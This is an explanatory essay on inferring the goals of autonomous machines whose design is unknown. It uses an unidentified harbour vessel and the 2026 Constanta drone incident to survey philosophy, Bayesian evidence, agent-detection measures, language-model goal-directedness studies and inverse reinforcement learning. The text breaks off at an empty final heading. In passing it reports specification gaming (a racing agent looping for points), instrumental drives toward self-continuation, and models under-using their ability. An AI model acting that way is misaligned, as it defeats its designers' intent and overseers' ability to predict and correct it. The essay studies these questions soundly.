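# Predicting the goals of an autonomous machine whose design is unfamiliar

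## What is the problem, and what would count as solving it?

An autonomous machine selects its own actions for long periods without a person directing each one. People normally predict what such a machine will do from how that kind of machine works. An engineer who knows that a type of torpedo steers toward engine noise can say a good deal about where a particular one will go without having seen it. The engineer is relying on the torpedo's design principle, the general scheme by which a machine turns inputs and internal state into action. If an opponent built the machine, or if nobody knows who did, observers may not know its design principle and would need another way to find out what it is pursuing. Philosophers, codebreakers, intelligence analysts and AI researchers have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly without a shared name for it.

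### The harbour vessel

Suppose that an uncrewed vessel without markings enters a harbour and circles there for three days. It answers no radio calls, and nobody recognises its type. The harbour master thinks it may be mapping the seabed and the quays, guarding something in the harbour, or waiting to attack a particular ship. He would need to send a letter of complaint if it is mapping, keep small boats away if it is guarding something, and clear the port if it is waiting to attack, so a wrong guess could have serious consequences.

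Something close to this happened on 5 June 2026 in Constanta, Romania's largest port, where a naval drone was found tangled in a pollution boom. Romanian authorities said that jamming had cut its communications at sea, which implies that it drifted in by accident. MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026) carried the same account from Ukraine's navy, which said it had lost control of the drone and had warned Romania. Yet the drone's approach looked a lot like deliberate navigation towards a target. According to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta*, it had come through a gap only 60 feet wide and lay about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance, across from a liquid bulk terminal. It blew up about four hours after the alert, but the authorities had already evacuated the port and nobody was hurt.

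The people in Constanta had two advantages over the harbour master. They could recognise the type from its fittings (a camera platform, a satellite terminal, rows of antennas), and the owner got in touch. A month later, Ukraine confirmed that it had lost four such drones the day before the explosion (Popescu, 2026, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*). Romania and Ukraine then began discussing a protocol under which Ukraine would warn of lost drones and program them to explode early (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents*). When the maker is known and willing to talk, outsiders can learn a machine's instructions and even get them changed.

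Most unidentified vessels probably have more ordinary purposes than this one. In July 2026 the US Coast Guard said that operators had been running several uncrewed vessels in and near major West Coast port approaches without telling the local port captains, and that this limited its ability to assess the risk. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard responded by asking operators to call ahead, which suggests that it took them for legitimate businesses or researchers.

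### Three things "its goal" can mean

When the harbour master asks for the vessel's goal, an answer could describe what the vessel's makers wanted, what it was instructed to do, or what its workings actually tend to bring about.

These goals can differ even when nobody makes a gross mistake. Suppose the owners' intended goal is to keep intruders away from their fuel pier. Their engineers turn this into a reward function, which expresses a goal numerically by scoring each state or action, and they award one point whenever an approaching boat turns away. A machine that learns from this score may end up charging at dinghies on the far side of the harbour, because scaring them into turning away also earns points. Someone who had interviewed the owners would expect the machine to guard the pier, but someone who had read the reward function might foresee the problem.

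*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes nearly the same distinctions for machine learning. The ideal specification is what the designer really wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer writes down, and the revealed specification is the system's observed behaviour. In one example, a system playing a boat-racing video game learned to earn the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting its boat on fire and never finishing the race. The developers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, and someone who saw only the loops would be unlikely to guess that a race was involved.

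The revealed specification covers only what the machine has done, but the harbour master needs to know what it would do in a new situation, such as a warship coming in tomorrow. The word "goal" on its own is best kept for what the machine's workings tend to bring about, including in circumstances that have not yet come up. How often this differs from what the maker intended depends on how the maker produced the machine.

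### Physical, design and intentional stances

The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a system, using a chess computer as the example.

To predict an object's behavior from the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of nature to its actual state. This works in principle for anything, but Dennett called it a "pointless and herculean labor" for a chess computer, since one would have to trace the electrical energy through the whole machine until it printed a move.

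Taking the *design stance* means predicting a machine's behavior from what each part is for, ignoring the physics. A typist who knows nothing about the metal in a typewriter still knows that a bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. Such predictions hold as long as nothing breaks. Similarly, someone who has a chess computer's program can work out its reply to any move by following the instructions.

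Dennett thought that the best chess programs had already become too complex for anyone, even their designers, to predict from their design. A human opponent does better with the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine has certain goals and information, working out the most rational move, and expecting that move. Dennett said this does not require the machine to "really" have beliefs or desires, only that the assumption be useful for calculating what it will do.

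When a machine's design is unfamiliar, observers cannot use the design stance to predict what it will do, at least at the level that matters. They can still tell that a propeller is for pushing and a camera is for seeing, but not how the machine uses the camera's input to control the propeller.

A case in which observers still had the scheme shows how much they lose without it. In September 2022 an uncrewed vessel of a previously unreported type appeared on a beach outside a Russian navy base in the Black Sea. The Maritime Executive's *Mysterious Uncrewed Vessel Washes Up in Russian-Occupied Crimea* listed a camera, a laser rangefinder and two steel protrusions on the bow that could be detonators. Covert Shores' *Ukraine’s New USV Compared* considered it alongside earlier explosive boats, from the American Civil War to the Houthi movement in Yemen, and judged that it was probably another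 one. About five weeks later uncrewed vessels attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, and Gairola and Pape, writing for the defence publisher Janes, thought that they may have been similar to the craft on the beach. The analysts therefore seem to have identified the vessel's purpose correctly from a few photographs. But although the model was new, its design principle was more than a century old, and the rangefinder and protrusions were informative only to people who already knew what an explosive boat was.

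Observers who can't use the design stance can still use the physical and intentional stances. Physics limits what the harbour vessel can do, so they can estimate its top speed, how long its fuel will last and, from how low it sits in the water, how much weight it might be carrying. But they can't tell from these estimates whether it is carrying a heavy sonar or a heavy bomb.

The intentional stance looks more promising, but in chess we already know the most important input, which is that the computer is trying to achieve checkmate. In the harbour, observers don't know the vessel's goal. They have to work backwards from its actions, and to do that they must also assume something about what the vessel can perceive and how well it plans. If it turns away from a patrol boat, it may be avoiding capture, obeying the collision rules, or mistaking the patrol boat for a rock. Dennett accepted that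 attributions of belief and desire depend on each other in this way, and he asked what could constrain them.

His answer was to imagine a trip to a distant planet whose inhabitants could be as unlike humans as you like. He argued that a visitor could still predict their behaviour if natural selection had shaped them. Selection would have fitted them to survive and reproduce, so the visitor could work out what helps and harms them and attribute desires accordingly. This method relies on the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that evolution designed them well. For the harbour vessel, we can be sure only of the regularities. It may have no need to survive, as an explosive boat would not, and we don't know whether anyone designed it well.

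The Constanta case also shows how the intentional stance can mislead. The drone was no longer working as designed, so an observer who assumed it was rational would have mistaken its route through the 60-foot gap for a choice. Dennett had noted that breakdowns are predictable only from the physical stance.

### What can be known about motives in advance

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). He called this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, even if a machine is clever enough to steer through a busy harbour, we can infer very little from that skill about its final goals.

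Bostrom added that the motives of an artificial mind can be "far less human-like" than those of a creature from another planet. Such an alien would have evolved, so it would be unsurprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its one fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom was discussing likeness to humans, but his point also bears on prediction, because evolution is what made the goals of Dennett's aliens predictable. In that respect, an artificial mind may be harder to predict than an evolved alien.

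In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a version of the thesis but says that it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. Other goals are so complicated that an agent could not function while consulting them. Armstrong's weaker claim is that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little, and he concludes from it that people will have to find out a machine's goals directly.

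It is also a thesis about which minds are possible, not which are common. Armstrong notes that any actual AI will come from a specific team with specific methods and aims. Somebody paid for the harbour vessel, and people rarely buy vessels to count sand. The harbour master can therefore reasonably start from the purposes people usually send boats out for. But this is an assumption about boat owners, and the machine's intelligence is no further evidence for it.

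Bostrom did not think that prediction was hopeless, and he named three routes to it:

- *Design competence.* If the designers can make the machine stably pursue the goal they set for it, then one can predict that it will pursue that goal. The observer has to know what the designers wanted and has to have grounds for thinking that they succeeded.
- *Inheritance.* If the makers copied the machine directly from a human mind, as in a detailed emulation of a brain, it may keep that person's motives. Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.
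- *Convergent instrumental reasons.* Some things, such as continuing to exist, help with a very wide range of final goals, so a capable machine will probably pursue them as instrumental goals whatever else it is after.

How much is left of each route depends on what the observers are missing.

| What is unknown | Design competence | Inheritance | Convergent instrumental reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
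| The design only | Weak: the maker's aims are known, but only the maker's track record suggests whether the machine shares them | Fails, unless the maker is known to copy human minds | Available if the machine is capable enough |
| The maker only | Fails as a route from the maker's wishes; observers may still read the goal from the design | Available if the design is visibly a copy of a human mind | Available if the machine is capable enough |
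| Both | Fails | Fails | Available if its behaviour shows enough capability |

The harbour vessel is in the bottom row. Using the surviving route, observers may well predict correctly that it will try to stay afloat, save fuel and avoid capture, at least until its job is done. But a mapper, a guard and an attacker would all have reason to do these things, so the prediction doesn't help observers tell which of the three the vessel is.

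### Measuring progress

To say how near, one needs a measure of evidence. The mathematician Alan Turing used one for codebreaking during the Second World War. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that became public much later, called it the factor principle. It is Bayes' rule in odds form. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a new piece of evidence $E$:

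$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first term on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, however vivid it is or long it took to collect.

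The harbour master initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the vessel is mapping, a 30% chance that it is guarding and a 10% chance that it is attacking. These numbers and the ones below are invented, and only their pattern matters. The vessel circles for three days, which any of the three might do, with a probability of perhaps 0.30 for a mapper, 0.35 for a guard and 0.30 for an attacker. On the fourth day, it begins to place itself between each arriving ship and the fuel pier. A mapper would hardly ever do that (0.02), a guard often would (0.40), and an attacker occasionally might (0.10).

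| Hypothesis | At the start | After three days of circling | After the fourth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 60% | 57.1% | 7.4% |
| Guarding | 30% | 33.3% | 86.4% |
| Waiting to attack | 10% | 9.5% | 6.2% |

Three days of watching the machine circle changed the probability of an attack by half a percentage point, while its different behaviour on the fourth day nearly settled whether it was mapping or guarding. Turing measured the strength of evidence in decibans, where one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. For distinguishing guarding from attack, the circling provides about two thirds of a deciban of evidence and the fourth day about six.

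Observing more laps would not help much either. Turing multiplied factors only for evidence that is independent given a hypothesis, and laps are far from independent, because a machine that circled on Monday will very likely circle on Tuesday whatever its goal.

Intelligence analysts have a non-numerical version of the same idea. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) calls evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can infer that a patient is ill but little about the illness. Heuer observed that when analysts compare the evidence with every hypothesis, they often find that most of what supported their favourite explanation also fits the others.

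The rule compares only the hypotheses on the list, which is a particularly bad weakness when the machine is unfamiliar. Turing worked through a case where three intercepted messages all had the same two letters in the same two places. He put the prior chance that this was a rule of the cipher at about one in five million, but the three messages raised the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour. He then called the argument partly fallacious because it allowed for only two possibilities, a fixed rule or pure chance, when there might always be "other theories not yet suggested."

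The harbour master's list has this kind of gap because it omits a jammed rudder, which would also make a vessel go round in circles. If a jammed rudder has a 5% chance at the start and would produce the circling with probability 0.9, the three days of circling raise its chance to about 13%, even though they don't help distinguish between mapping, guarding and attack. In Constanta, too, the right answer was none of the three. An observer can reserve some probability for "something else", but can't say how likely circling is under a hypothesis that nobody has stated.

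Turing also remarked that probability theory is most effective when the codebreaker already understands the type of cipher and only has to find the key. It is less useful for identifying the type, though it can still help decide between specific rival theories. An uncrewed boat of a known model with unknown orders is like a known type of cipher with an unknown key. If the boat's design principle is unknown, an investigator must first think of specific rival theories, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply.

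### The next lap and the new situation

After three days, anyone on the quay can predict the harbour vessel's next lap to within a minute or so without knowing its goal. This shouldn't count as progress on the problem, because the harbour master needs to know what the vessel will do when a naval ship arrives, when a boom closes the harbour mouth, or when the fuel runs low. A machine's policy is the full rule that determines what it does in each situation, and the laps show only a small part of the vessel's policy. The three hypotheses all predict the laps, but they predict different behaviour in other situations.

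This suggests that solving the problem would mean being able to predict what the machine will do in important situations observers have not yet seen, with probabilities that turn out to be about right. Observers would not always need to identify a single goal. If two hypotheses about the goal lead to the same predictions in every situation likely to arise, observers don't need to choose between them. There is also no fixed level of certainty to reach, since even a 6% chance of an explosion could be ample reason to clear a port.

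Dennett illustrates the difference between the two kinds of prediction with a mouse trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. One observer has recorded only the mouse's movements. Another thinks that the mouse wants food and takes the bar to be the way to get it. Both predict every trial correctly until the bar is moved an inch further away. Then the first observer should expect four steps and a jab at the empty air, while the second expects a fifth step.

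Dennett used the example against the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, and he could assume the mouse would take the fifth step because everyone knows roughly what mice are like. A machine of unknown design may take the extra step, or it may jab at the air until its battery runs out. In the second case, pressing the bar was never its goal, and it may not have had one.

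## How can observers tell whether the machine has a goal at all?

Some machines that seem to pursue a goal are only reacting to their immediate surroundings. An observer who assumes such a machine has a goal will wrongly expect it to find another method when its usual one stops working.

### The blue-minimizing robot

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, gave a well-known example in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). A robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around, and fires the laser wherever the camera image's blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say it wants to destroy blue objects.

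Alexander then imagined a grey projector casting a hologram of a blue object. A robot that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector, at least once it knew how projectors work. This robot fires at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. He also imagined someone putting a colour-inverting lens over the camera. The robot accepts the lens and starts shooting at yellow things, although a robot that was trying to destroy blue things would resist the lens or correct for it. He concluded that the robot is executing its program, not minimizing anything, and that if anyone had a goal involving blue, it was the people who wrote the program.

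These tests are not decisive, because a robot with a goal could behave in exactly the same way. In a comment under the post, Wei Dai described one that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, prefers there to be no blue ones, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. It would also fire at the hologram forever, because its grid can't represent a projector. So the hologram test rules out the goal of removing blue only if we assume the robot understands its surroundings.

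This may not matter for prediction, since the two robots do the same things. Observers can usefully ask whether assuming the machine has a goal and will find a way to reach it predicts its behaviour in new situations better than assuming it responds in a set way to what it sees.

### Purpose as feedback

An earlier attempt to define purpose from the outside was a short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). It grew out of a project during the Second World War, in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

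Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the machine along the way. A torpedo that steers toward engine noise meets this condition, but a machine that cannot sense light doesn't meet it when someone aims it at a lamp, even if it hits the lamp.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that outward behaviour fits too many purposes. For example, if the harbour vessel keeps correcting its course to stay fifty metres from the fuel pier, it must be getting signals from the pier, but it may be guarding the pier, surveying it or using it as a landmark.

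In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's many objections to their paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man to run him down if mechanical sensors steered it instead of a driver. The man should certainly get out of the way in both cases. But the car's purpose is already clear in their example, and observers of an unfamiliar machine don't have that knowledge. They can tell from feedback that the machine is tracking something, but they can't tell why it is doing so.

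### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the question into a calculation. An observer records everything the machine senses, $x$, and everything it does, $y$, then calculates how probable those actions would be under each of two assumptions.

One assumption is that the machine is a device, which simply maps inputs to outputs. The observer takes a large set of possible devices $d$, gives each a prior weight $w_d$, and averages the probabilities that they assign to the record:

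$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x)$$

The alternative is that the machine is an agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal. Here the observer needs a list of candidate goals $u$ and a planner, which is whatever turns a goal into a policy, mistakes included. The planner in the paper finds the best actions for a goal, takes one of them most of the time and does something else with probability $\epsilon$. The observer averages over all values of $\epsilon$, so there is no need to know in advance how error-prone the machine is. This gives a probability $\pi_u$ for each goal, and averaging over goals gives

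$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule then yields

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

One way to tell is to check whether describing the machine by a goal is shorter than describing its mechanism and still predicts its behavior well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is a clearer case. Its policy network can play well without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive, but "it wants to win at go" is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

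Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. For a device, each move depended on the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, which allows more than 100 trillion rule tables. An agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each mixture assigned to the path, so a lower score means a better fit.

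| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 99% |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, over 99% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, over 99% |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, over 99% |
| Heads for magenta, then goes to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, over 99% |
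| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, 92% |

The verdicts look sensible, and the test handles clumsiness well, but several verdicts depend on which possibilities the experimenters allowed. The path that changes direction gets an agent score of 30.3 only if agents can switch goals midway. If they can't, the score rises to 92.1 and the path looks like the work of a device. The random path is 92% likely to be a device mainly because the calculation includes no third option.

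The circling path is more worrying for the harbour master. A machine whose goal was to patrol would also go round in circles, but patrolling isn't one of the four goals, so the calculation could only attribute the circling to a device. The same is true of the wall-following path, since "avoid walls" isn't one of the four goals either.

A machine without a goal can also be mistaken for an agent. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, including a recording of the shortest route to the magenta balloon. The triangle would then be classified as an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1, because the device tables cannot represent a recording. If someone moved the balloon, the triangle would still go to the balloon's old position.

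In theory, an observer could avoid choosing lists of devices and goals by including every computable one and giving less weight to those that take longer to describe. But Orseau and colleagues point out that a planner is itself a program, so the set of all devices already contains every agent. Describing a system as a device therefore takes at most about the length of the planner more than describing it as an agent. Penalising slow programs helps, but the penalty then counts devices' computing time and not agents' planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest handicapping agents to compensate, though it's hard to see how an observer would know how large the handicap should be.

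Orseau and colleagues also say in a footnote that they ignore Dennett's design stance. This suits the harbour master, who has no knowledge of the design. But it leaves no separate category for a machine that was built for a purpose and has since broken down, as the Constanta drone seems to have done.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Agents* that a test like the one above could mistake the rock for an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does. They proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

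The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If experimenters move the cheese mostly to the left, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it starts going left. The mouse should also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

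The method can also separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, an algorithm based on such interventions correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. Observers must be able to change how each part of the situation works, and the machine must find out about the change and respond optimally. An unfamiliar machine that never learns of the change will look just like the rock.

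On this definition, the blue-minimizing robot isn't an agent, because it keeps shooting after shooting stops working. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, whose policies are usually frozen once training ends.

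This is awkward when nobody knows who made the machine. The harbour vessel might fail the test on its own and still carry out its makers' plan very well, so "not an agent" should not reassure anyone. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, offer a definition that depends not on how a system came about but on whether its internal states can be consistently read as beliefs about a partly hidden world, with actions that make sense given those beliefs. But observers would need to see those internal states, and even a machine with no outputs can have such a reading.

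### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a machine's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ (a ranking of outcomes expressed in numbers) than by guessing at random:

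$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the machine's real policy, $a_t$ is its action in situation $s_t$, and $n$ is the number of actions available. The predicted policy $\pi_\beta$ favours actions that are better for $U$, more strongly as $\beta$ increases, and is otherwise as random as possible. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a consistent aversion is just as predictable.

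The measure can also search for the utility function that best fits the machine's behaviour, but that function might not be the goal the harbour master is looking for. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where a machine had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As they widened the goal area from one square to four, the score for the true reward function fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting function stayed between 32 and 36. The machine always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true one. If someone fenced off those squares, an observer relying on the best-fitting function would not expect the machine to go to the next nearest goal squares.

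When a machine can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, its goal-directedness score is provably at least as high for the step as for the outcome. Observers can therefore detect goal-directed behaviour before they see where it leads, but they can't tell from the score whether they have found the goal or a step on the way to it.

### Measurements on language-model agents

With AI models, researchers can at least state a goal and see how hard the model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. They measured how well a model did each part of a task on its own, calculated how well it should therefore do on the whole task, and compared this with its actual result:

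$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result at full ability} - \text{random result}}$$

A goal-directedness score of 1 means that the model used all the ability it had. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted tasks that involved building towers from three to five blocks, and most scored below 1. In one task the models had to measure the blocks with an unreliable ruler, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

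These scores come from models available in early 2025 and are out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the method measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short, so a low score could mean that a model was pursuing something else. Nobody could calculate the score for a machine whose instructions are unknown.

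In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a grid. In one version they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward it. When there were two equally short routes, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but an observer might well conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals.

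They then trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model took the walls, the goal and itself to be. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The hologram test could not make this distinction. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the model's moves fitted the real grid better overall than the reconstructed one, and simple changes to its internal activity did not reliably change what it did. The researchers also needed thousands of grids with known contents to train the small network, and nobody has comparable data for interpreting the harbour vessel's internal states.

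### Goals that nobody listed

Every measure here depends on someone choosing the right goals or variables to consider. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a machine strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score. But if the variables include the machine's own actions, any machine that behaves consistently gets the maximum score, because its behavior fits the goal of doing exactly what it does. Kenton and colleagues note that if the true goal is missing from the model, their method will label whatever leads directly to it as the goal. For example, an observer who never thought of the fuel pier might conclude that the vessel's final goal is to block ships.

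Economists can use a test devised by Sydney Afriat to check whether any utility function fits a set of choices, without listing candidate functions. But someone still has to decide what counts as a choice and what the options were.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and such goals can be divided ever more finely without limit. They think any score describes only how well somebody's formal model fits the system.

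They are probably right, but a good fit is enough for prediction if it still holds in the situations that matter. For example, the harbour master needs to know whether the vessel's goal is to sink one particular tanker or any tanker only if a second tanker is due.

Rajcic and Søgaard also give an example that is harder to dismiss. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about may behave in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score available there, so it isn't evidence that the mouse has no interest in cheese. If the harbour vessel is waiting for a particular ship that is still at sea, its three days of circling may be what a competent attacker would do, but a machine with no goal and a jammed rudder would circle too.

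## Can its goal be read from watching it?

Suppose the harbour master's engineers have ruled out a jammed rudder and assume that the vessel is pursuing a goal. They could try to infer that goal from the vessel's movements, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts with a policy and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function.

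### What a reward has to satisfy

Observers first describe the machine's surroundings as a set of states. A simplified harbour has three in a row: the mouth, the middle and the fuel pier. In each state the vessel has two actions, moving one place in or one place out, and it stays put if it tries to go in from the pier or out from the mouth. A reward function $R$ gives each state a score. A discount rate $\gamma$, here 0.9, sets how much a point is worth if it comes one step later.

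The observers see that the vessel always goes in, and they want to know which rewards would make this the best possible policy. Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the vessel collects from state $s$ onwards if it keeps going in, so that $V(s) = R(s) + 0.9\,V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next place it reaches. The policy is optimal if going in always leads to a place with at least as high a $V$ as going out would. With three places, this comes down to two inequalities:

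$$R_{\text{pier}} \ge R_{\text{middle}} \qquad\qquad 0.9\,R_{\text{pier}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{middle}} \ge R_{\text{mouth}}$$

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved a general version in 2000, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Label the actions so that the machine always takes action $a_1$. Its policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

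Here $P_a$ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $R$ is the list of rewards. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the list of values $V$, so the formula is the same comparison as in the harbour.

Ng and Russell wanted to infer the reward because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." The harbour master would want to know the machine's goal for the same reason. It might help predict what the machine will do when a warship arrives, which a list of its past movements doesn't cover.

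### Rewards that fit equally well

Many different rewards satisfy the two inequalities.

| Reward at pier, middle, mouth | What it favours | Reason to break through a boom around the pier? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Being at the pier | Yes |
| 50, 0, 0 | Being at the pier | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | Being anywhere but the mouth | No |
| 7, 7, 7 | Nothing in particular | No |

Multiplying every reward by 50 doesn't change which policies are better than others. Adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't either, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, notes that this is only true if the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, a vessel that earns a point for every step has a reason not to scuttle itself, because that would end the task.

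The pier-seeker and mouth-avoider hypotheses are a more serious problem, because both fit everything the vessel has done so far but predict different behaviour when somebody lays a boom. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better or worse than another.

Ng and Russell proposed two tie-breaking rules. Observers should prefer rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. With a suitable balance between them, the rules assign one point to the pier and nothing to the other two places. That's a sensible guess, but the rules would give the same answer for a vessel whose only goal was to avoid the mouth.

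Another kind of ambiguity is less obvious. Suppose the reward function gives the vessel 90 extra points for every step that ends in the middle, and takes away 100 points on the following step. At a discount rate of 0.9, the penalty exactly cancels the bonus, so the two have no effect on what the vessel does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that observers can't detect such cancelling rewards from behaviour in a single environment, however much data they collect.

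A machine's mistakes can help an observer infer its goal. Researchers often assume that a machine makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, with the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. A vessel of this type that avoids the mouth would leave the pier half the time, because it loses nothing by going to the middle, while one that seeks the pier would usually stay. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that if this model of the planner is exactly right, the inferred reward will rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

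Observers learn less about a machine's goal if it never errs, since they see only the action it rates highest and not how much lower it rates the others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes completely deterministic experts from its guarantees for this reason. An unfamiliar machine may well be closer to this case than a person is.

A goal is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would distinguish it from other possible goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that for a planner with the right kind of randomness, observers can identify the reward, up to a constant, by watching the machine in sufficiently different environments. Choosing such environments requires experiments, and the result assumes that observers know the planner.

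### Any behaviour fits any goal

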